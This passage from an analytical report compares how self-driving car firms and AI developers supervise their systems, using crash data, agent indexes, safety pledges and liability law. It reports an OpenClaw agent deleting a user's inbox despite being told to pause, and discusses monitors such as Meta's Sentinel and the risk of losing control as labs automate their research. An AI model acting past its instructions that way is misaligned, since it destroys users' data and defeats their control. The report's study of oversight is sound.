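Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was much closer to the leader, Waymo. In 2018 Cruise's cars averaged 5,205 miles between interventions in California, compared with 11,154 for Waymo's, according to Axios' *By the numbers* (2019). Axios warns that these rates are a poor way to compare companies. A company will look better than another with equally good cars if it tests on quieter roads or tells its operators to wait longer before taking over.

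By 2023 both Cruise and Waymo ran driverless cars in San Francisco. The city had asked state regulators to set safety requirements before allowing robotaxis to expand there (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023), but the regulators allowed unlimited expansion.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise's software then tried to pull the car over, which is sensible after most minor collisions, but in this case it dragged her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have stopped to find out where she was.

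Cruise lost its permits partly because of how it described the crash. Cruise and GM commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise then filed with its regulators (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise planned to play the full video without explaining it, but in three meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody told them what they had missed. The law firm found no intent to deceive regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings.

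On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. According to CBS News, the grounds included a finding that the cars weren't safe for the public and a charge that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the state in effect required it to put a human back in the car. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise also faced a separate fine of up to $1.5 million, a far less serious penalty than losing the right to run the service. GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

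Cruise may be a follower that matched the leader's autonomy with a less reliable car, which would be an example of substitution, but the evidence is thin. Quinn Emanuel didn't examine Cruise's safety processes or why it expanded so quickly. Neither the 2018 intervention rates nor a single crash started by a hit-and-run driver can show how the two companies' cars compared in 2023. Cruise's silence about the dragging is good evidence of a poor relationship with regulators, but a company can hide an accident regardless of how much autonomy it grants its cars.

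### Waymo's head start

Waymo removed the driver first and has gone furthest in doing so. In 2018 it drove 1.2 million of the 2.05 million miles that 48 companies tested on California's roads. Waymo (2019) reports that its operators took over once every 11,017 miles, half as often as the year before. Axios reported a slightly higher figure.

Later studies compare its driverless cars with human drivers:

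| Driverless miles | Measure | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift (2026)* summarises the insurance results. The reductions barely change, to 86% and 90%, when the comparison is with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features. *Where ADS Crashes Differ (2026)* reports that a study of 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's own staff worked on much of this research, but insurance claims are hard for a company to manipulate because people hit by its cars have good reason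 to file them.

These figures justify Waymo's expansion better than they justify its first driverless rides, because a company can't collect driverless miles until it has removed the driver. The earlier evidence was weaker. A car that needs help every 11,017 miles isn't obviously ready to drive without it, though many of those interventions may have been precautionary.

A company that drives more can also build up evidence sooner. Fortune (2026) cites an NHTSA estimate that the average American crashes every 500,000 miles. If a self-driving car crashed at exactly that rate, the chance that it would cover *M* miles without a crash would be about

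exp(−*M* / 500,000)

A car that crashed as often as the average driver would have less than a 5% chance of driving 1.5 million miles without a crash, so a company would need about that many crash-free miles to be reasonably confident that its cars were at least as safe. Waymo drove most of that distance in California in 2018 alone. A small follower might need years, and any crash would make that take longer.

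This favours the complement claim, since the leader can justify removing the driver before anyone else can. It also helps explain Uber's decision. If a company needs miles to improve its cars and prove they are safe, and needing operators limits how many cars it can run, then supervision delays the point at which the cars can drive without it.

Waymo's cars still hit people. The NTSB is investigating a crash in Santa Monica, California, in which one struck a student, who reported minor injuries. Waymo, with nearly 3,900 cars and over 500,000 paid rides a week, filed 46 monthly crash reports for June 2026, according to EVwire, while Tesla filed none. These counts are weak evidence of which is safer, because a fleet of 50 cars with Waymo's crash rate per car would have had a better than even chance of no crashes that month.

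### Tesla's customers and robotaxis

Tesla's best-known driving software, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), requires the customer to supervise, so on paper it has less autonomy than a Waymo car. But Tesla relies on ordinary drivers to supervise, which Uber's operator failed to do after three weeks of training. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to Tesla crashes in 2016 and 2018.

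Such crashes have continued. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified the three deaths from heavily redacted federal records. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier, and calculates that crashes grew faster than miles driven. But the share of those miles driven in towns, where crashes are more common, also rose from 36% to 42%. Tesla advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have.

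Tesla's robotaxis are a separate service, and it removed the people from them gradually:

| Date | Supervision |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | About a dozen cars in Austin, Texas, each with a safety monitor |
| January 2026 | Tesla starts removing monitors from some cars |
| March 2026 | About 35 monitored cars in Austin and one without a monitor |
| September 2026 | Cybercab service starts in Austin without drivers |
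| October 2026 | NHTSA estimates a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis |

The March figures come from Electrek (2026), which relied on volunteers who tracked the cars through Tesla's app. NHTSA's estimate appears in its *ODI Resume* (2026), a file on a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The estimate doesn't include a separate count of robotaxis that run without a monitor.

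Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in its first eight months in Austin, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). That is one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles driven. Fortune compares this with Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver, which makes the robotaxis' crash rate about four times as high. Their rate is more than eight times as high as the NHTSA figure of one crash every 500,000 miles.

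The same method would make Waymo look bad too. TechSpot reported in late 2025 that Waymo's cars had been in 1,267 crashes over about 125 million driverless miles, or one every 99,000. By Tesla's benchmark, that is more than twice the human rate, although the matched studies find that Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. Self-driving companies must report minor bumps that many people would never report, so the human benchmarks understate how often people crash.

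Comparing Tesla directly with Waymo reduces the gap to a factor of 1.7. Tesla had only 14 crashes, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, and the difference could just barely be due to chance. It is probably real, though, because Tesla's cars had monitors on board. As Electrek points out, the monitors presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone would have done worse.

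By November 2026, Tesla's new Cybercab had been in eight crashes in two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. Both crashes with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver on board. The worse crashes almost certainly involved cars with a human on board because Tesla was testing those cars in more dangerous conditions.

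Removing the monitor didn't end human involvement either, so an empty driver's seat can make a company seem to trust its software more than it does. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla classed one crash as a remote operator collision, and Motorhead found five cases in later reports in which remote staff had intervened.

Tesla began removing the human monitors from its robotaxis after roughly 800,000 miles in Austin, too few to show that the cars matched human drivers even if none had crashed. Tesla may have had better evidence privately, because it could draw on data from its customers' supervised driving. Yet for months it kept monitors in nearly all its robotaxis while Waymo ran thousands of cars without them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a company that is behind compensates by giving its systems more autonomy.

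### Comparing the four

Waymo has the strongest published safety record and runs the most cars without a driver, as the complement claim predicts. The substitution claim could still be true if the followers delegated more than Waymo would have with equally unreliable cars. Testing this for Uber would require knowing how many people Google put in its cars when those cars needed help every 13 miles. Testing it for Cruise and Tesla would require comparing how reliable their cars were when they first went driverless with how reliable Waymo's were at the same stage.

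Uber is the best candidate for a company that granted its cars more autonomy to make up for weaker technology, but it had other reasons to hurry. Morris notes that Uber was losing a great deal of money and hoped driverless cars would free it from paying drivers. It might have cut its operators even if its technology had matched Waymo's. The law also mattered, since San Francisco's regulators quickly stopped Uber's tests after its cars ran red lights, while Arizona's stayed hands-off until after Herzberg's death.

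Choosing Uber and Cruise as examples also biases the evidence towards substitution, because they are famous for what went wrong. Most of the 48 companies testing in California in 2018 were behind Waymo. Apple came last, with a human taking over every 1.1 miles, and it never offered driverless rides. If falling behind generally made companies cut supervision, we would expect more cases like Uber's among them.

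Crash rates could be stronger evidence if they covered the same roads and counted the same events. One study, described in the paper on liability pricing, compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with supervised ones and with Uber's human drivers, all within San Francisco. Tesla has made such comparisons harder. It was the only operator that fully redacted its crash descriptions, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026). That may be changing, since The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a public description of a September 2026 crash in which a robotaxi hit a pothole in Dallas.

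Austin would now be a good place to compare Tesla with Waymo, because both run driverless cars there. But the comparison lacks a count of the miles Tesla's cars have driven in the city with nobody on board.

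## Which AI developers give agents more freedom and fewer checks

AI developers reveal much less than self-driving car companies about how closely people supervise their systems. Two indexes collect what developers publish, and companies with weaker models mostly do badly in them. These results are only weak evidence that companies make up for weaker models by granting more autonomy, because the indexes measure disclosure much better than oversight. The evidence from individual products is mixed.

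### Autonomy across thirty agents

For the latest AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues chose thirty general-purpose products from 95 candidates. Each could work with little supervision and had either many users or an important developer. For each agent they recorded 45 pieces of information, including when it asks for approval and how a user can stop it. They relied on public documents and any demos they could access, and didn't test how the agents behave. Only four of the thirty developers sent substantive comments.

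An agent's autonomy seems to depend more on the kind of product than on who makes it. Six business platforms let agents run without human involvement during a task, for example whenever a new email arrives. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make three of them, and IBM, Glean and n8n make the other three. By contrast, agents that work in a programmer's command line ask before they edit files or run commands. A leading developer can therefore sell both one of the most autonomous products in the index and one of the most cautious.

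Browser agents allow a slightly fairer comparison because they all do similar work. Users can't easily step in once Perplexity's Comet or the agent from the startup Browser Use has begun a task, while OpenAI's Atlas and Opera's Neon have a mode for watching critical actions live. The two most permissive agents come from small companies, which fits the claim that developers with weaker AI compensate by granting more autonomy. But Opera doesn't make a leading model either, and the index has only five browser agents. Small companies can also use the leaders' models, so they may be compensating for having fewer customers rather than for worse AI.

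The pattern is similar for stop buttons. Developers document a way to pause or stop twenty of the agents, but Staufer and colleagues found none for four that act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. None of these four developers has a leading model. But Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models, and a person must approve its actions unless the business that sets it up decides otherwise. Breeze is thus weaker than many agents on documented stops but stricter than some on default approvals, so its ranking on oversight would depend on which measure was used.

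### Safety grades and capability rank

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of products. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. They graded against fixed standards, not on a curve, and chose for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The overall score is the average of the domain scores, on a scale that runs from 0 to 4.3:

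| Company | Safety score | Has published a safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No |

The three companies that rank highest for safety also have the strongest models, in the same order as in Artificial Analysis's ranking that November. If safety and capability were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 84 chance of the same three of nine companies leading both lists. DeepSeek ranks near the bottom for safety, and it had no model in the top ten of a public leaderboard when the institute chose its companies in April.

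Nationality explains only part of the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.3, while Meta and xAI, which are also American-owned, average 1.0. Money doesn't fully explain it either, since Meta is very profitable but scored half as high as Anthropic.

However, the four companies that didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey also have the four lowest scores. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and it let companies supply evidence that wasn't public. A secretive company therefore loses marks regardless of its actual practices. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

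One of the six domains, current harms, depends less on what companies choose to publish, because it mostly covers how models perform on safety tests and what harm they have caused. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C in this domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C−, and Meta got a D−. On risk assessment, where reviewers look for documented evaluations, the two Chinese companies got an F, while the leaders got a C+. Much of the difference between the leaders and these two laggards may therefore be in documentation. That isn't true of every laggard, because xAI and Mistral also failed on current harms.

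Neither set of grades is a good measure of autonomy. None of the 37 indicators measures how much an agent may do before someone approves it. The closest one covers whether a company has technical controls to catch misbehaving models during internal use. It is part of the existential safety domain, where the three leaders got a D+, a D+ and a D, and everyone else failed. The reviewers found the leaders' plans inadequate too, and said these companies scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

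### Disclosure is not oversight

Claude Code, as described earlier, is very well documented and often runs with approvals off. Similarly, OpenAI publishes separate safety reports for ChatGPT Agent and its coding agent, Codex, but also makes one of the six platforms where agents run without human involvement. Conversely, a company that publishes nothing about its agent may design it to require approval at every step.

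Staufer and colleagues list Z.ai as the only one of their five Chinese developers that publishes a safety framework, whereas the Future of Life Institute counts it among the companies that have none. They probably disagree because they apply different standards. Staufer and colleagues accept general statements on safety and trust in their agent index, while the institute's reviewers wanted a plan for managing the risks of frontier models. A developer that is behind in capability can therefore look careful or careless depending on the standard, even if it supervises its systems in the same way.

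High scores for leaders are also consistent with the complement claim. A company that tests its agents thoroughly and monitors them well has better grounds for letting them work alone. Caro-Burnett's correlation between autonomy and rich controls suggests that many developers offer both together. The grades would favour the substitution claim only if the low scorers also required fewer approvals, and establishing that requires looking at what their products do.

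### Startups, open-source agents and Chinese phones

Manus is a startup whose agent carries out long tasks from a single instruction. Staufer and colleagues found public information on only one of eight safety items for it, which ties it with the Chinese developer Moonshot for the worst result in the index. Agents of the same type averaged 4.5. Manus's agent is one of eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns, but that group also includes Claude Code, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Enterprise, so this doesn't distinguish startups from leaders.

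OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to accounts such as email, drew wide attention and considerable alarm in early 2026. According to AI Agent Store's *Daily AI Agent News* (2026), Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, said that her OpenClaw agent deleted her entire inbox even though she had told it to pause. Yue had human oversight on paper, because she could tell the agent to stop. But a person who can stop an agent only by sending it a message depends on the agent to obey, which works worst with the least reliable systems. A switch that cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox would work regardless of how the agent behaved.

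It is hard to count OpenClaw as evidence that developers behind in capability compensate by granting more autonomy, though. Its users choose what to connect it to and which company's model to run it on, so they can give broad permissions to one of the best models available. Volunteers who contribute code also have different motives from a company that is losing customers to a rival. The case does show that people, including some who work on AI safety, will accept broad permissions when a product offers them.

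Chinese developers are a better test because they usually run their own models. Three of the five Chinese agents in the index can operate a phone or computer directly. An agent that reads a phone's screen and taps its buttons can potentially use every app on it, including banking apps, without the app makers' agreement. Alibaba's MobileAgent has this access but no documented way to stop the agent.

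However, an agent can have broad access without much autonomy. A phone agent could reach every app and still ask before each payment. Developers may also have chosen phones because so much of daily life in China runs through phone apps, a reason that would apply even if their models were the best in the world. Only one of the five Chinese developers documents a safety framework and only one documents compliance with common security standards, but Staufer and colleagues note that the others may comply without saying so publicly. The Chinese cases are consistent with developers who are behind loosening control, but each could also be explained by product, market or disclosure habits.

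### Muse and Dots

Meta and OpenAI offer a much closer comparison, because they launched similar personal agents three weeks apart. Meta was behind. In September 2026 it was trying to keep pace with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), although its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the new model "very competitive" with the frontier. *Life After Llama* reports that the first Muse Spark had fallen short in coding and in agentic work, which is what a personal agent does. If developers that are behind compensate by having their agents ask users fewer questions, Muse should ask fewer than OpenAI's Dots.

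It doesn't seem to:

| | Meta's Muse | OpenAI's Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 8 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| Works while the user is away | Yes | Yes |
| What it does unprompted | Makes suggestions | Reads connected apps with read-only tools |
| Sensitive actions | Asks before it sends an email, for example | Asks first |
| Purchases | Asks first | Asks first |
| Who sets its permissions | The user, service by service | The user |

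Meta (2026) checks Muse with a separate agent called Sentinel, which runs on the same machine and must approve Muse's actions before they reach the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user. This kind of safeguard might have protected Yue's inbox. But SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel matches each action to an existing policy that authorises it, so a user who grants broad permissions at the start may be asked few questions later. Muse can also negotiate for its user, and Meta's announcement doesn't specify whether every message in a negotiation counts as sensitive.

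Dots have similar limits. According to Reynar (2026) in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, a dot that hasn't been asked for anything looks for ways to help using tools that can read the user's apps but not change them. One tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, wrote the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what it may do alone and can pause it at any time. Payments through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

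Meta launched first and offered Muse free for most uses, while OpenAI initially offered Dots on its more expensive plans, partly because they need a lot of computing power. So Meta may have compensated for a weaker model with price, reach and an early launch, none of which requires removing approval prompts. OpenAI also had a reason to hurry, since the press immediately described Dots as its answer to Muse, though the company must have been working on Dots for more than three weeks.

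OpenAI's launch of Dots also shows that a developer's decisions about releasing models can be only loosely related to how much autonomy it gives agents. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), the launch came less than a day after OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra. The delay alone would have made OpenAI seem cautious that week, even though its new always-on agents might have suggested the opposite.

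These comparisons rely mostly on what the two companies say about their own products. It would be more convincing to give Muse and Dots the same hundred errands and count the approval requests. But the available information suggests that the trailing company kept about as many checks as the leader, even though dropping them would have been an obvious selling point for its product.

### Microsoft's draft code

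Microsoft's own models trail the leading developers' models, and the company has chosen to emphasise human control. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, which THE Journal reported on that month. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than get around the rules. This suggests that Microsoft is not trying to make up for weaker AI by giving it more freedom.

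Contest theory allows for a trailing firm to supervise its agents more closely, since that is one way to differ from the leader. Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, and many businesses in the Infosys and HfS survey said they restrict even their most advanced agents. Microsoft may therefore promise control for the same commercial reasons that another firm promises convenience.

Microsoft also hadn't yet used the draft code in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Its Copilot Studio is one of the six platforms in the agent index on which businesses can run agents without human involvement. The code covers how Microsoft's models should behave, but a model that always accepts shutdown can still run overnight unsupervised. Microsoft is evidence against a general rule that developers who are behind loosen control, though the evidence would be stronger if the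 code had already changed how Microsoft's products behave.

### Leaders delegate their own research

The companies with the best models use them heavily to build the next ones. METR, given access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up, with some uncertainty, to AI's help with the research. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

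The complement claim predicts this. A weak agent that spoils half its experiments wastes expensive computing time, while a good one lets a laboratory run more experiments than its staff could supervise. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often when a second agent reviews its riskier actions.

But agents can be used heavily without having much freedom. A researcher might ask Claude for a thousand pieces of code a week and read every one. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the work is divided. No comparable assessment exists of a laboratory that is behind, so Meta or DeepSeek might delegate just as much of its research to worse systems. The evidence shows that leaders delegate a lot, but not that they delegate more than laggards do.

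The leaders' own checks have gaps. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its external tests relate to internal use, so OpenAI may look worse only because it answered. An outside review also found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents in 2026.

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier model development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Uber also became more careful only after an accident, but it was far behind Waymo at the time, while OpenAI was at or near the front. Accidents therefore seem able to change a developer's behaviour whatever its rank.

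Customers can see when a shopping agent stops asking questions and can switch to another, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory can see how much of its research AI does without review. Several of the index's reviewers nevertheless think that Anthropic and OpenAI are risking an irreversible loss of control by racing to have AI improve itself. The companies with the best grades may therefore give AI the most autonomy in the industry, in work that the indexes are least able to measure.

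### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

In the race models, a leader may take fewer precautions because a reckless competitor is close behind. Some leading AI developers have now written similar reasoning into their safety policies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in 2025, sets out the safeguards the company requires before releasing models with dangerous capabilities. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute writes that the update "leaves room for adjustments on requirements contingent upon competitor behaviors". Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026, commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. Another comment describes this condition in general terms: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar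 practices."

The index also reports that Google DeepMind effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta weakened its own. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

A company with such a clause has a reasonable argument for it. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, the leader may protect almost nobody by holding back, and may lose its influence over how the technology develops. But the condition gets easier to meet as competitors multiply. If a leader has eight rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 57%. If only the two closest rivals could build a model that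 dangerous, the chance is 19%. The clause would therefore bind the company much more if it were read strictly, to cover only rivals that can do comparable harm.

These clauses could also hide substitution. If a trailing company drops a safeguard and the leader then drops it too, as its policy allows, the two will look the same, as did the two firms in the earlier example that both ended up without human review.

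The retreat is limited evidence about how much freedom developers give agents. The pledges cover pauses in development and safeguards against catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but rarely how many approvals an ordinary agent needs. Leaders did most of the weakening, but companies without pledges had none to weaken, so we can't infer much from this about which developers are more careful. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral have published no framework that meets the institute's definition, and reviewers found xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

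A company may also never use a clause that lets it relax safeguards. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, says on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit that description very well. Neither the delay nor the clause shows what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to take the lead.

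Governments use the same reasoning. Curi and colleagues report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The United States was ahead at the time, so the country in the lead was refusing to slow down for fear of one behind it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have all endorsed the option of a pause, but none has offered to stop first. They would want well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on terms that everyone can verify.

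### What Anthropic refused and xAI accepted

In negotiations in 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it gave up the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI, whose models trail Anthropic's, committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints".

This is the industry's clearest case of a trailing company offering freedoms that a leader withheld. When the leader rejects a customer's conditions, a company with a weaker model can win the business by accepting them, and the customer may prefer a slightly worse model that it can use as it likes. The trailing company doesn't need to believe that its system is reliable enough for weapons, since soldiers and civilians would bear most of the harm from the system's mistakes.

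But the difference between Anthropic and xAI may have other causes. Anthropic's founders have made safety central to its identity, and xAI's leadership has objected to restrictions on AI on political grounds. Either company might have taken the same position if it had the other's models. The other developers' policies don't consistently follow their capability rank either. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave up earlier bans on military use and sought defence partnerships, as did Anthropic. Mistral, at the bottom of the safety index, sells to European armed forces and disclaims responsibility for how they deploy its systems.

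The phrase "without ideological constraints" is also much broader and vaguer than a term about weapons. It doesn't commit the Pentagon to letting xAI's model choose targets, and the Pentagon's own policy on human judgment still applies. xAI removes one possible obstacle to autonomy, but the military decides whether to grant the model more of it.

Anthropic's limits didn't guarantee much oversight in practice either. Reports linked its model to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. As with the Patriot crews in Iraq, a person who makes the final decision may simply approve what the machine proposes. A ban on fully autonomous weapons still allows this, so the difference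 between what Anthropic and xAI allow may be smaller in war than in their policies.

### Laggards that build their own models

Most of the permissive startups are weak evidence for or against the strict form of the substitution claim, because they can buy the leaders' models. Companies that lag in capability and deploy their own models are better evidence. Alibaba's MobileAgent has wide access to a phone and no documented stop. xAI accepted military uses that Anthropic ruled out. Muse requires about the same approvals as Dots, and Microsoft has promised more control than its rivals. These four developers made quite different choices, so lagging in capability can't be the main thing that determines how much freedom a developer gives its systems.

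What developers sell, and to whom, explains more about how much freedom they give agents than whether they are behind. Meta wants billions of ordinary people to trust Muse with their email and bank cards, and a single unwanted purchase could put many of them off. Microsoft also has reason to be careful, because its customers have auditors and legal departments. The Pentagon asked its suppliers to remove restrictions, so a company that wanted the contract had a reason to comply. A developer that is behind seems most likely to loosen control when its customer wants that and someone else would suffer from the mistakes.

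Being behind could still have a smaller effect that these differences make hard to see. The indexes can't isolate it because capability rank varies with country, secrecy and type of product. Neither index records how reliably each agent does its work, either. Muse could provide better evidence over time. If Meta drops Muse's approval prompts as its models improve, that would favour the complement claim. If Meta instead drops them after its models fall further behind, while OpenAI keeps its own, that would be the first good example of the substitution claim among consumer agents.

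## What would make the trade less attractive

A laggard drops human review when it expects to gain more than it loses, so changing those gains and losses could change its decision. Most of the evidence on what would work comes from theory or from other industries. Fernández Domingos and Han say race experiments like theirs should next test liability, monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns, among other things.

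### Making developers pay for errors

In the review formula, a firm keeps its reviewers if *L*, the loss it bears from an uncaught error, is above a threshold. Liability law raises *L* by making the firm pay for damage to customers and bystanders.

A company whose agent acts alone might try to escape liability by arguing that nobody at the company chose the harmful action. California ruled out that defence with Assembly Bill 316, which the governor signed in October 2025. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't claim as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The bill's author says it will encourage responsible development and use (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

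The law doesn't make developers pay for every mistake. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person shares the blame. That last argument gives developers a small reason to keep approval prompts. If an agent asks before each payment, its developer can blame the customer who clicked "approve", but gains nothing by ensuring that the customer reads the request.

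Insurance can undo the effect of liability. If a firm pays the same premium whatever its agents do, the insurer bears the losses and the firm has no financial reason to pay for review. A premium that rises with the error rate avoids this. In the earlier example with a loss of 4 per error, the laggard's unreviewed agent makes 1.2 errors an hour, so an insurer would have to charge at least 4.8 an hour to cover them. That would take everything the agent's successes earn, so the laggard would keep its reviewers. The leader's premium would be only 1.2 an hour, so it would still profit from dropping review.

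Insurers don't yet know how to set such a premium. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses because nothing in them excluded AI. But a single fault in an AI inspection system can let through a whole production run of defective goods and produce thousands of identical claims at once, and insurers have little history from which to estimate how often this will happen.

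Many insurers are therefore preparing to exclude the risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms for American business liability insurance, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that more insurers were applying to use them, though nobody yet knew how many would. The insurer Berkley has an exclusion for professional and directors' liability that applies to almost any use of AI. Some insurers write their own definitions of AI, and *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* notes that these include autonomous agents. Cyber insurers such as Beazley and QBE are reviewing their policies too. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as an attacker under existing policies, or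 who is liable for what it does.

An exclusion puts the loss back on the company that bought the policy. If the company has money, this is a good reason to keep people in charge. It does little to deter a company near bankruptcy, which couldn't pay for a disaster anyway, and it leaves the victims with no insurer to claim from. Compulsory insurance would work better there, because the company couldn't operate until an insurer had examined its agents and agreed to cover them.

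Some startups want to sell that kind of cover. Harbor, a San Francisco company that raised $10 million in 2026, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad decisions, and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a strong reason to watch it properly. Nobody knows yet whether Harbor can do this well enough to make a profit.

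Liability has much less effect on states. Russia is unlikely to compensate the families of the three people its drone killed in Zaporizhzhia, and its army doesn't face higher insurance premiums after an accident.

### How large a penalty would stop a race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates the penalty that would be needed if an unsafe AI could ruin both rivals. Two equally capable players race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The prize is worth *V*, deployment costs *I*, the AI is safe with probability *π*, and a catastrophe costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the player that deploys first can expect

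*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the player that waits can expect

−(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Each player wants to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the AI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each player 100. The smallest prize that would justify deployment depends on which losses the player counts:

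| What the player takes into account | Smallest prize that justifies deployment |
|---|---|
| Only the advantage of going first | 12.5 |
| Its own expected loss from a catastrophe | 37.5 |
| Both players' expected losses | 62.5 |

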